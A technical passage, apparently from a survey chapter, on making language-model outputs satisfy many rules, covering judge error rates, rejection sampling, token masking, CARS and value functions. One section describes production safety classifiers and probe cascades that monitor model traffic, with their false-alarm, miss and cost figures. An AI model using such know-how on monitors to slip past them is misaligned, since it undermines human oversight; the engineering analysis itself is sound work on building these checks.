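So far the checks have been exact. Suppose instead that each of 20 filters wrongly flags 1% of the answers that meet its rule, and that the filters err independently. An answer that meets all 20 rules passes every filter with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the filters block 18% of valid answers. If they all wrongly flagged the same answers, they would block only 1%. To block only 1% with independent errors, each filter could wrongly flag only about one valid answer in 2,000.

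Redrawing turns false alarms into extra drafts, and if all valid answers are equally likely to trigger them, the output distribution doesn't change. Misses, where a judge approves an answer that breaks a rule, do more damage. Take a judge with 1% false alarms and 5% misses on each rule, and a model that meets each rule half the time. The judge sees a met rule and approves it with probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. It sees a broken rule and approves it with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The chance that an approved rule is really met is therefore

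$$\frac{0.495}{0.495 + 0.025} \approx 0.952.$$

An accepted answer follows all 20 rules with probability $0.952^{20} \approx 0.37$, so nearly two-thirds of accepted answers break at least one. If the model meets each rule 90% of the time, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.891/0.896 ≈ 0.9944 that an accepted answer follows a given rule, and about 89% that it follows all 20.

Drawing more answers can't fix this, because the next accepted answer is just as likely to contain a missed violation. The judge's mistakes also make redrawing seem to need fewer drafts than it does. In the hard case, the judge accepts about one draft in 480,000, although only one in 1,048,576 is valid.

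The table shows the share of accepted answers that truly meet all 20 rules, with false alarms held at 1%.

| Judge's miss rate per rule | Rules met 90% of the time | Rules met 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 1% |
| 5% | 89% | 37% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.25% | 99% | 95% |

A 5% miss rate is probably optimistic for rules checked by a judge. When Xu and colleagues tested judges, about 90% of criteria passed and any two judges disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. If the disagreements split evenly, each judge approved about a quarter of the criteria the other failed. Nobody knows which judge was right in those cases, but the first row of the table may be closer to practice than the second.

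A model that breaks fewer rules therefore not only needs fewer drafts but also gives the judge fewer violations to miss.

### What production classifiers cost

AI labs run filters on live traffic, mainly to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used language models trained to recognize text that breaks a written list of rules. One prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic with a broader list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

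Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a shadow deployment alongside the live product. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the extra compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% figure from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system lowered refusals by only about a third from that level. The evidence for the compute saving is stronger, since the new system used 3.5% as much compute as the older design.

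OpenAI's compute overhead has been higher, at least around launches. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that models reasoning about safety policies used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, which adds up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns about the risks.

Anthropic did the same in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which had separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above because it includes correct detections and counts sessions, each of which can contain many queries. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8,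 instead of being refused. This made false alarms less disruptive for users and allowed Anthropic to set a wider safety margin.

The margin accounted for most of the biology interventions. At launch the biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including ones about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained it. In testing, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 in September.

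### Running cheap checks first

An answer has to pass every check, so a program can stop checking at the first failure. The order of the checks affects how much compute they use, but not which answers pass. If check 1 uses $c_1$ units of compute and passes a share $p_1$ of answers, running it before check 2 uses $c_1 + p_1 c_2$ on average. The reverse order uses $c_2 + p_2 c_1$. Comparing the two shows that if the checks are independent, the check with the lowest ratio of compute to failure probability, $c/(1-p)$, should go first.

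Running code checks first can greatly reduce the number of drafts a judge has to read. Suppose code can check ten of the rules in the hard case and the other ten need a judge. Only one draft in 1,024 passes the code checks, so the judge reads about a thousand drafts per valid answer instead of a million, though the model still has to write the million.

Production systems use a related method when a single rule has both a rough check that takes little compute and an accurate one that takes more. They run the rough check on every output, and the accurate check only on outputs that the rough one flags. A false alarm from the rough check uses some extra compute but doesn't block the output by itself, whereas a miss is final because the accurate check never runs on that output. Developers therefore set the rough check to err on the side of flagging.

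In an intermediate design by Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final design replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. A probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe added almost no compute and passed on only 5.5% of the traffic, the total fell to about 0.055, or an eighth of the previous figure.

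*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving at Google DeepMind. The system relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and sends only the cases in between to a language model. It made better decisions than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The study covered only the screening of users' prompts for cyberattack requests, so the result may not carry over to rules about outputs.

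### Merging many checks into one

Checking an answer with 20 separate judges means processing it 20 times, and each judge produces its own false alarms. A developer can instead train a single classifier on the whole list of rules to give one verdict, then set one threshold to control the total false-alarm rate instead of dividing that rate among 20 judges. Anthropic's classifiers work this way within each area of risk.

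The main disadvantage is that a single verdict does not identify which rule was broken, and a system needs that information to repair an answer instead of starting again. Changing a rule also means retraining the classifier. Models that take the policy as input along with the text avoid this retraining, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still be more accurate.

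Errors still compound when a model reads many policies at once. If OpenAI's test used ten policies and the errors were independent, the larger released model's score of 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the model's accuracy when it reads them one at a time, so the accuracy lost by combining them is unknown.

Merging classifiers doesn't always save compute. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that processed the whole exchange, compute rose by 50% because a larger model had to process the answers. Refusals on production traffic nearly halved, from 0.073% to 0.038%.

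A system can also combine several checks of the same rule into one decision. The final system adds the probe's and the second classifier's scores, with nearly equal weights, and applies a single threshold to the sum. This helps most when the two make different mistakes. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

### Improving the proposal before rejecting

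Redrawing takes many drafts only because the base model rarely meets all the rules in the same draft. A system can instead draw from a different distribution, called the proposal, whose drafts meet the rules more often, and still reject every draft that fails.

The accepted answers then follow the proposal restricted to valid answers, not the base model restricted to them. Kim and colleagues make the trade-off exact in their method, GUARD. Write $q$ for the proposal, $A$ for its acceptance rate and $q^*$ for the distribution of accepted answers. For every valid answer, $q^*(y) = q(y)/A$, and therefore

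$$\log\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)} = \log\frac{p^*(y)}{q^*(y)} - \log A.$$

Averaging over the target distribution gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q^*) - \log A.$$

The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after rejection, and the second, $-\log A$, is the log of the expected number of draws per accepted output. Neither can be negative, so a proposal close to the target guarantees both low distortion and a high acceptance rate. If the proposal is the base model, the distortion is zero and the second term is $-\log Z$. A high acceptance rate alone does not guarantee low distortion, since a proposal that always writes the same valid answer has $A = 1$.

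Prompting is the easiest way to change the proposal. In one test, the small model Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". Without a prompt, about one in 435 drafts did. Asking for the word greatly raised the acceptance rate, but the accepted texts were far from the target distribution. The word clustered near the beginning, while in the target distribution it was spread fairly evenly. The accepted texts were also more alike, scoring 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with 0.032 for the target (lower means more varied).

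Whether this loss of variety counts as a distortion depends on what the developer wants to preserve. If the rules belong in the prompt anyway, the prompted model is the natural base model, and redrawing from it is exactly faithful to that model. The loss matters when the standard is the unprompted model, as in this test.

GUARD starts with the prompted model as its proposal $q$, draws samples, and adjusts the proposal's parameters to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$, where $p^*$ is the target distribution. As the proposal improves, more of its samples are valid, so later training steps have more to learn from. Ordinary fine-tuning on valid answers from the base model doesn't have this benefit, and it ended up further from the target.

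In the "amazing" test, training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the number of drafts per answer from 435 to 2.4. The score for shared sequences stayed low at 0.040. In a second test, GPT-2, an older small model, had to write very positive endings for stories with negative openings, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

Training in the first test had a budget of 800,000 drafts. Each later answer saves about 433 drafts, so it takes about 1,850 answers to make up for the drafts used in training. In the second test, with 1.5 million drafts, it takes about 7,600 answers. Neither estimate includes the compute used to update the parameters.

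Both tests imposed a single rule on short texts, so they don't show how close a trained proposal can get to the target when 20 rules apply. Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining distortion with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which moves between valid answers so that its samples approach the target over time. Each move took at least as much computation as a full round of redrawing, and the sampler converged too slowly to be practical.

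## Checking each token: masking, token rejection and remembered failures

Redrawing whole answers takes many drafts because one bad token can get an answer rejected. For many rules, a system can instead check each token before adding it, replace any that would break the rule, and keep the text before it.

### Masking, step by step

Masking adds a check to the ordinary generation loop. At each step:

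1. The model computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
2. A checker tests each token to see whether the prefix, extended by that token, could still become a valid answer.
3. The program sets the probability of every failing token to zero.
4. It adds up what remains, a sum called the local pass rate $s$ here, and divides each remaining probability by $s$.
5. It draws the next token from the result.

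Suppose the earlier rule against words of more than five letters applies and the text so far ends in "north". If the model gives "ern" probability 0.6, "east" 0.2 and all the tokens that end the word 0.2 in total, then $s = 0.2$. Masking removes "ern" and "east" and multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens by five.

For fixed formats such as JSON, software can do most of this work in advance. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes how libraries such as llguidance, Outlines and XGrammar turn a format into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads text. A given token always leads from a given state to the same next state, so a program can list the allowed tokens for every state before generation starts. These lists can take a lot of memory. The table for one grammar with 1,106 states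 would have needed 824 MB, and the standard software tested could not compile it. The paper's more compact method needed 3.4 MB.

Rules written as arbitrary code have no such table, so the checker has to test the tokens one by one. With 100,000 tokens and 20 rules, that is up to 2 million checks per step, or 800 million for a 400-token answer. The checker can skip the remaining rules once a token fails one, but it must check every allowed token against all 20. In a test by Lipkin and colleagues on strings that had to match a pattern, masking took 6.91 seconds per answer, compared with 0.10 seconds for the unconstrained model. They left masking out of their other four tasks because it was too slow.

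### How masking distorts the distribution

Masking doesn't account for how likely the model is to break a rule later. Botta and colleagues prove with a small example that this changes the output distribution. A model writes three binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely each time, and the string must contain at least one 0. Seven of the eight possible strings are valid, so the target distribution gives each valid string probability 1/7. Masking forbids nothing until the first two digits are 11, when only 0 is allowed. So 110 gets probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, and each of the other six valid strings gets 1/8. The total variation distance from the target is 1/4 − 1/7 ≈ 0.107.

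To match the target, a sampler would have to weight each token by the probability that the model will go on to produce a valid string after it. This probability is 1 after an initial 0 and 3/4 after an initial 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 4/7, not 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking is exact at a step if and only if this probability is the same for every allowed token.

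The running task meets that condition if each block counts as a single choice, because no block affects whether later blocks meet their rules. A system could check each block as it is written, redraw only that block if it fails, and still follow the target exactly. It would need about 22 block draws in the mild case and 40 in the hard one, compared with 164 and 21 million for redrawing whole answers. With most real rules, however, earlier text does affect whether later text complies.

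When early choices do affect later ones, the distortion can be severe. In an example from Lipkin and colleagues, a model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and a rule requires the second letter to be "a". The model writes "a" 1% of the time after "a" and 99% of the time after "b", so "ba" has probability 0.92 in the target distribution. Masking keeps the first letter's original probabilities and forces the second letter to be "a", so "aa" gets probability 0.90.

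The local pass rates measure the distortion of each answer. Masking divides by $s_t$ at step $t$, so it gives a valid answer $y$ probability $p(y)/(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n)$, while the target gives it $p(y)/Z$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{mask}}(y)} = \frac{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n}{Z}.$$

For 110, the local pass rates are 1, 1 and 1/2, and $Z = 7/8$. The product of the pass rates divided by $Z$ is 4/7, and multiplying by this ratio corrects the probability from 1/4 to 1/7. Particle methods use the product of local pass rates as a weight for the same purpose.

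In ordinary text, a low local pass rate often means that the mask has led the model to text it would not otherwise have written. Lipkin and colleagues give the example "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" under the five-letter rule. Every word is short enough, but the model now has to end the last word at "mortg", which it would almost certainly have continued.

Measurements with real models are limited to small sets of valid answers, because researchers can compute the target only for those. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. The total variation distance between masking and the target ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It was 0.996 for strings of 16 balanced brackets, an extreme case in which the unconstrained model produced a valid string only about once in ten million tries.

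Distortion can also make outputs violate an instruction in the prompt. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues asked the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. When they masked its output to fit the earlier five-digit rule, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because every string that began with 0 had to be 00000.

### When every rule is satisfiable but all of them together are not

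Masking with several rules usually means running one checker per rule and allowing only the tokens that all of them accept. This can fail even if every checker is perfect. Suppose an answer must cover four topics in at most four sentences, with at most one topic per sentence, and the model has already written one sentence about something else. Each checker accepts this prefix, because the answer can still cover any single topic and is within the length limit. But the three remaining sentences can't cover all four topics, so no valid answer starts this way.

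The problem appears only after the fourth sentence. The length rule then allows only the end marker, and the rule for the missing topic forbids it. Every token has probability zero, and the computation used to generate the last three sentences was wasted.

*ChopChop* (2025) defines a prefix as completable if some continuation makes it valid. In its terms, a checker is sound if it accepts only completable prefixes, and complete if it accepts all of them. Combining perfect checkers for separate rules does not preserve soundness, but it does preserve completeness, since a prefix that can satisfy all the rules can satisfy each one.

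A joint automaton restores soundness. It runs the automata for the separate rules side by side, and each of its states is a combination of theirs. A program can then delete every combination that cannot lead to a valid ending and mask the tokens that lead to deleted combinations. Suppose that keywords define the topics in the example. At the end of each sentence, the automaton has to track the number of sentences so far (zero to four) and which of the four topics have appeared. That makes 5 × 16 = 80 combinations. Only 16 of them can still lead to a valid answer, namely those in which every sentence so far has covered a new topic. The mask would therefore have stopped the model from finishing the off-topic sentence.

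The drawback is that the joint automaton can be very large. Ten automata with five states each can produce one with $5^{10}$ states, or about 9.8 million. Its lists of allowed tokens would fill about 7.3 terabytes at 745 KB per state, the figure implied by the 824 MB table above. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which combines a rule about syntax with a rule about meaning, notes that removing unreachable and redundant states can help but that the sizes still multiply in the worst case. Required words are one such case because, as *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) explains, the automaton has to track which of the words have already appeared, and 20 words have about a million possible subsets. Rules that overlap are much easier to combine. Ten maximum lengths, for example, reduce to the strictest one.

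Some rules can't be merged into a single grammar of the same kind. Programming languages and nested data formats usually need context-free grammars, because finite automata can't match brackets nested to any depth. *TreeCoder* (2025) gives the standard example of two context-free grammars that can't be merged into one. For strings of a's, then b's, then c's, one grammar can require as many a's as b's, and another as many b's as c's, but no context-free grammar can require equal numbers of all three. A system can still run two parsers side by side, but without a length limit, no algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether any string satisfies both.

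Another way to avoid dead ends is to keep a complete valid continuation in reserve. The method in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) commits to a prefix only if it has already verified a continuation that fits in the remaining length, and it uses that continuation if it finds nothing better. This ensures a valid output, but it returns one answer per input and doesn't try to sample from the target distribution.

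A joint automaton doesn't remove the distortion either. It shows whether a prefix can still lead to an output that meets the constraints, but the target distribution depends on how likely the model is to produce such an output from that prefix. Nie and colleagues prove that computing this likelihood exactly is intractable for general context-free grammars, even if the base model ignores the preceding text.

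### Drawing tokens until one passes

If the model's likely choices are mostly valid, a program does not need to test the whole vocabulary. It can draw a token from the model's distribution, check it, and draw again if it fails. This is redrawing applied to a single token, so the accepted token has the same distribution as under masking. The expected number of draws is $1/s$, which becomes very large when the model strongly prefers forbidden tokens.

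Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, the method of Lipkin and colleagues, removes each rejected token from the distribution so that the program never draws it twice. This doesn't change the ratios between allowed tokens, so the result still matches masking. The program draws a particular forbidden token $x$ before any allowed one with probability $p(x)/(p(x)+s)$, so the expected number of draws is

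$$1 + \sum_{x\ \text{forbidden}} \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+s}.$$

In the "north" example, this is 1 + 0.6/0.8 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.25, compared with 5 for plain rejection. The sum depends mainly on the few forbidden tokens that are at least about as probable as all the allowed ones combined. Thousands of very improbable forbidden tokens add little unless $s$ is tiny too. The program rejects each forbidden token at most once.

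Skipping most of the vocabulary creates a problem for anyone who wants to correct the distortion, since the correction needs $s$ and the program no longer computes it. The method estimates $s$ by continuing to draw after it has found its token, still without repeating rejected ones, until it finds a second allowed token. Let $\psi_0$ be the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and $n$ the number of rejections in both rounds together. The estimate is

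$$\hat{s} = \frac{1-\psi_0}{n+1}.$$

A single estimate can be far off. In the "north" example, it can be anywhere from 0.07 to 1, but the average over all possible sequences of draws is exactly 0.2, the true value. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased in general, which is all that particle methods need to stay correct. The second round raises the expected number of checks in this example from 2.25 to about 3.7.

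In the pattern-matching task, the method typically checked two or three tokens per step. With 20 rules, that is at most 60 rule checks instead of 2 million. The number grows when the rules conflict with the model's most likely tokens, so more capable models, which break fewer rules, need fewer checks.

The table shows results on all five tasks, with versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. "Token rejection" is the adaptive method without any correction. "Corrected" uses the estimates of $s$ to weight five answers generated in parallel. "Whole answers" draws ten complete answers and discards the invalid ones. Each cell gives accuracy and seconds per example, but for molecules a score from 0 to 1 for how drug-like they are replaces accuracy.

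| Task | Base model | Token rejection | Corrected | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0%, 0.79 s | 56.9%, 1.07 s | 60.8%, 5.33 s | 60.0%, 2.76 s |
| JSON | 68.3%, 2.37 s | 78.1%, 3.78 s | 90.3%, 10.51 s | 84.5%, 6.24 s |
| Planning goals | 3.2%, 1.07 s | 18%, 0.77 s | 52.8%, 2.62 s | 20.5%, 4.55 s |
| Molecules | 0.15, 0.52 s | 0.57, 0.58 s | 0.57, 1.52 s | 0.54, 1.96 s |
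| Pattern matching | 57.0%, 0.10 s | 99.3%, 0.13 s | 99.0%, 0.36 s | 78.1%, 0.28 s |

Token rejection was about 50 times as fast as masking on pattern matching, and just as accurate. This speedup applies to rules that a program can only test one token at a time, because libraries with precomputed tables avoid most of the computation in masking.

The correction made no difference on molecules or pattern matching, where the checkers accept a prefix only if a valid completion exists. It raised accuracy on the other three tasks, most of all on planning goals, so much of its benefit may come from abandoning dead ends, prefixes with no valid completion, rather than from restoring the model's relative probabilities. That would make it more valuable for long lists of separately checked rules, which create more dead ends. But on database queries, drawing ten whole answers was almost as accurate and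 took about half the time.

### Learning from earlier samples

Masking and token rejection keep no information from earlier answers. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm, ASAp, that does. It generates its first answer by masking and stores the total probability of the tokens the mask removed at each position. These records give an upper limit on the probability that the model reaches a valid answer from each prefix it has visited. ASAp uses these limits as weights when generating the next answer, and each further answer can only tighten them.

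The five-digit example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the model gives both digits equal probability and the first answer is 00000. After the initial 0, the mask removed half the probability at each of the four remaining steps, so the chance of a valid continuation was 1/16. For the next answer, the algorithm gives an initial 0 a weight of 1/2 × 1/16 and an initial 1 a weight of 1/2. The first digit is now 0 with probability 1/17, exactly as in the target.

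Realistic tasks have far more prefixes. Park and colleagues compared ASAp with masking on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 answers per problem from Mistral-7B. On two sets of programming problems, ASAp came closer to the target than masking, reducing a measure of total squared error from 2.26 to 1.24 on one set and from 1.85 to 0.80 on the other. On a small set of sentence-parsing problems, the error rose slightly. For some problems, the distribution had barely improved after all 2,000 answers.

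Getting closer to the target produced more correct answers only if the model was good at the task. On one problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers out of 2,000, and masking gave 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, masking gave 363 correct answers and ASAp gave 69.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains the slow convergence. The algorithm can remove an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. When errors are common and varied, remembering them saves little compared with rejecting bad drafts. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took up to 20 times as long to run as masking.

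### CARS: remembering failures without distortion

ASAp returns every answer it generates, including early ones, whose distribution can still be far from the target. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), by Parys and colleagues, keeps a similar record but goes back to rejecting bad drafts, so every accepted answer follows the target distribution exactly.

CARS stores invalid prefixes in a tree whose branches are tokens. For each prefix $u$, it keeps the probability $p_u$ that the base model, continuing from $u$, avoids everything already known to be invalid. These values all start at 1. After each draft, CARS uses the checker to find every token that would have been invalid at each position up to the first violation, including tokens the model did not choose. Each of these tokens becomes a branch with value 0. CARS then lowers the value of every earlier prefix, back to the root.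 If the value of a branch falls by $x$, the value of its parent falls by $x$ times the probability of taking that branch.

To write the next draft, CARS chooses token $a$ after prefix $u$ with probability

$$p(a \mid u) \times \frac{p_{ua}}{p_u}.$$

When these factors are multiplied along a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave $p(y)/p_{\text{root}}$. Here $p_{\text{root}}$ is the probability that a base-model answer avoids every known invalid prefix. Every answer not yet ruled out therefore becomes more probable by the same factor. CARS rejects any invalid draft, and the accepted drafts follow the target distribution for the same reason as in ordinary redrawing. Removing more invalid prefixes lowers $p_{\text{root}}$ and raises the acceptance rate, but it doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of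 two valid answers.

In the five-digit example, 17 of the 32 strings are valid, so the first draft passes with probability 53%. If it starts with 01, it fails, and CARS removes all eight strings with that prefix, which raises the acceptance rate to 17/24, or 71%. If the next draft starts with 001, the rate rises to 17/20, or 85%. CARS can also remove invalid strings after a valid draft. A single draft of 00000, which is valid, would have exposed every invalid branch and raised the rate to 100%.

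CARS differs from older adaptive rejection methods by recording every invalid token at each position, not only the failure that occurred. In one programming task, only one of 128,256 tokens could begin a valid answer, and CARS removed all the others after a single check. In tests that generated input files for finding software bugs, the older approach still rejected more than 99% of drafts after 1,000 samples, while CARS was rejecting 70–95% after 100.

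The table shows how many drafts Llama 3.1 8B needed for 100 valid outputs.

| Output | Redrawing whole answers | CARS |
|---|---|---|
| JSON files | over 2,000 | 130 |
| XML files | over 2,000 | 440 |
| SQLite test files | over 2,000 | 1,004 |
| Acrylate molecules | about 2,100 (extrapolated) | 277 |
| Chain-extender molecules | 105 | 108 |

In the last row, nearly every draft was valid anyway, so there was almost nothing to save. Masking would need only 100 drafts in every row, but its outputs would not follow the target distribution.

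On database queries, CARS needed 1.11 drafts per question, compared with 2.06 for redrawing. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling with ten particles was about one percentage point less accurate than CARS, which is within the variation between runs, but CARS used about a ninth as many samples.

Running the model took about 76% of the time in CARS, checking the rules 18%, and maintaining the tree 4%. Memory is more of a concern, because the tree needed 431 MB in the median run but 285 GB in one planning task. A developer can stop adding to the tree at any point without losing exactness. Parys and colleagues prove that the expected amount of probability removed per draft never increases, so the early drafts matter most. They estimate that stopping after 100 samples in the planning task would have limited memory to about 2.5 GB and kept at least 70% of the improvement in acceptance.

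### Why the savings depend on the prompt

The probabilities in the tree apply to only one prompt. A new prompt changes how likely the model is to write each token, so CARS has to compute them again even if the rules are the same. Someone who generates a thousand test files from one prompt benefits from the tree for most of them, but a customer-service assistant that answers each question once benefits only after its first draft fails. The delay in getting a first valid answer shows up in tests by Özgü and colleagues, where CARS rejected 44–62% of its drafts and took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return that answer as their own method, which combines masking with a correction learned in advance.

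Even with a single prompt, the tree helps only if failures share early tokens. Parys and colleagues describe a rule that requires a particular token at position 20. The tokens before that position differ in each failed draft, so each failure rules out only a tiny share of the invalid answers. When they required a line of code that the model was unlikely to write, CARS accepted fewer than 0.1% of drafts and never reached 100 valid outputs.

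Long lists of independent rules can cause the same problem. Suppose each block in the hard case of the running task has thousands of equally likely wordings, half of which break its rule. The first draft lets CARS remove every invalid opening block, which roughly doubles the acceptance rate, from one in 1,048,576 to one in 524,288. Removing the invalid second blocks is much slower, because CARS must find them separately after each of the thousands of valid openings.

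### Rules that a prefix cannot settle

All of these methods depend on detecting a violation before the answer is finished, so they work best for bans and upper limits. Once a text has named a competitor or exceeded 150 words, later text can't undo the violation.

Requirements are harder to enforce, because almost any prefix can still meet them. Masking can enforce a required word by forbidding the end marker until the word has appeared, but the mask takes effect very late. In an earlier test, a model had to write 30 tokens including "amazing", which it did unprompted about once in 435 drafts. If the word is a single token, masking would allow anything for 29 tokens and then force "amazing". More than 99% of the outputs would end with the forced word, whereas in the target distribution the word is spread fairly evenly through the text.

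It is usually impossible to tell from a partial reply whether the full reply will follow a rule about tone, helpfulness, accuracy or consistency. For example, a reply that opens by describing a common treatment may go on to recommend it, which would break a rule against medical advice, or it may refer the customer to a doctor. A judge that reads only the opening has to predict what the model will write next, as a value function does.

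Wrongly rejecting a prefix does more harm than wrongly accepting one. A later check can still catch the violation if the checker accepts a prefix that cannot lead to a valid answer, but neither CARS nor the particle correction can recover valid answers that begin with a rejected prefix. A checker for these methods therefore has to accept a prefix whenever the prediction is uncertain.

CARS lets a developer check some rules only on finished drafts. The outputs stay exactly faithful to whatever the judge accepts, but the tree no longer reduces the number of drafts those rules require. Suppose there are twenty independent rules, and code can check ten of them on prefixes while the other ten need a judge. Even if CARS removes every violation of the first ten, it still needs an average of about three drafts per answer when each judged rule has a pass rate of 0.9, and 1,024 when the rate is 0.5.

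## Predicting whether a partial output can still satisfy every rule

A judge given only the beginning of an answer, or prefix, can only predict whether the finished answer will meet the rules. Such predictions come in two forms. A process verifier, as Botta and colleagues define it, returns yes if the prefix can be completed into a valid output, and no otherwise. A value function gives the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix, will produce a valid output.

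In the earlier example of three binary digits that must include a 0, a process verifier accepts either first digit, but the value is 1 after a 0 and 3/4 after a 1. Masking distorts the distribution because it uses only the verifier's yes-or-no answer.

### Why exact values give the target distribution

Write $V(u)$ for the value of a prefix $u$. Before the first token, the value is the joint pass rate $Z$. For a complete output, it is 1 if the output is valid and 0 if not. In between, the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later:

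$$V(u) = \sum_a p(a \mid u)\, V(ua).$$

A sampler can therefore draw token $a$ after prefix $u$ with probability $p(a \mid u)\,V(ua)/V(u)$, because these numbers add up to one. Multiplying them along a whole output cancels every intermediate value and leaves

$$p(y)\,\frac{V(y)}{Z} = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ meets all } k \text{ rules}]}{Z} = p^*(y).$$

A token that leads only to invalid outputs has value 0, so the program never picks it. The first draft is therefore always valid, and the program never discards anything. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the same identity for graded scores. CARS relies on the same cancellation but uses an upper bound on each prefix's value instead of the exact value.

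Computing $V(u)$ exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025) note in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* that this is intractable even for a rule as simple as "the sentence must end with the word *dog*". *GrammarRL* (2026) also describes the exact calculation as generally impractical.

### The exponential gap

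Botta and colleagues use a small example to show how many model calls a process verifier can save. A model writes $D$ digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only valid string is all zeros. Whole-output rejection needs $2^D$ drafts on average, and each draft takes $D$ calls, which makes $D \times 2^D$ calls in total. With a perfect verifier, the sampler can reject each 1 as soon as it appears and draw that digit again, so each digit takes two calls on average and the whole string takes $2D$. When $D = 20$, the totals are about 21 million and 40, the same as in the hard case of the running task.

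Most of the saving comes from keeping the good prefix rather than from noticing the failure early. In the running task, a sampler that stops at the first failure but restarts from the beginning still needs about 2.1 million calls.

### What no method can do without lookahead

Two other results in the same paper show that generation can be hard without such a verifier, even when a program can easily check finished outputs.

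In the first example, a model writes $D$ binary digits, and the rule is that the number of 1s must be even. The first $D-1$ digits are fair coin flips. The model then picks the last digit to make the number of 1s odd, unless the first $D-1$ digits match a secret string, in which case it makes the number even. The model can therefore produce only one valid output, and an algorithm can find it only by trying prefixes until one matches the secret. There are $2^{D-1}$ possible prefixes. Botta and colleagues state that any algorithm needs at least $2^{D-1}$ calls on average. Trying the prefixes in random order would take about half as many, but the number still grows exponentially.

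This rules out any general shortcut for searching an unfamiliar model from the outside, even when the rule is simple. It also shows that lookahead sometimes has to account for the model as well as the rule. Any prefix shorter than $D$ digits can be completed to a string with an even number of 1s, so a process verifier that checks only the rule accepts every such prefix and doesn't narrow the search. The value function solves the problem because it is positive only for prefixes of the secret string.

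The second result uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given total. A model writes one binary digit per number to mark which ones to include, and the rule is that the marked numbers must add up to the total. Checking an output takes one sum, and the model can be as simple as a series of coin flips, so nothing about it is hidden. But any efficient way to generate valid outputs would also solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can handle every easily checked rule, even with complete knowledge of the model.

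A perfect process verifier for the knapsack rule must therefore also be hard to compute, since a sampler with one would need to test at most $2D$ prefixes. The difficulty depends on the numbers being large. If the total is small, the problem is easy because an automaton can track the running sum.

### Coverage: the quantities behind the gap

Rohatgi and colleagues explain the gap with two ratios. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of a whole output. Action-level coverage is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of a single choice, which can be a token or a longer block:

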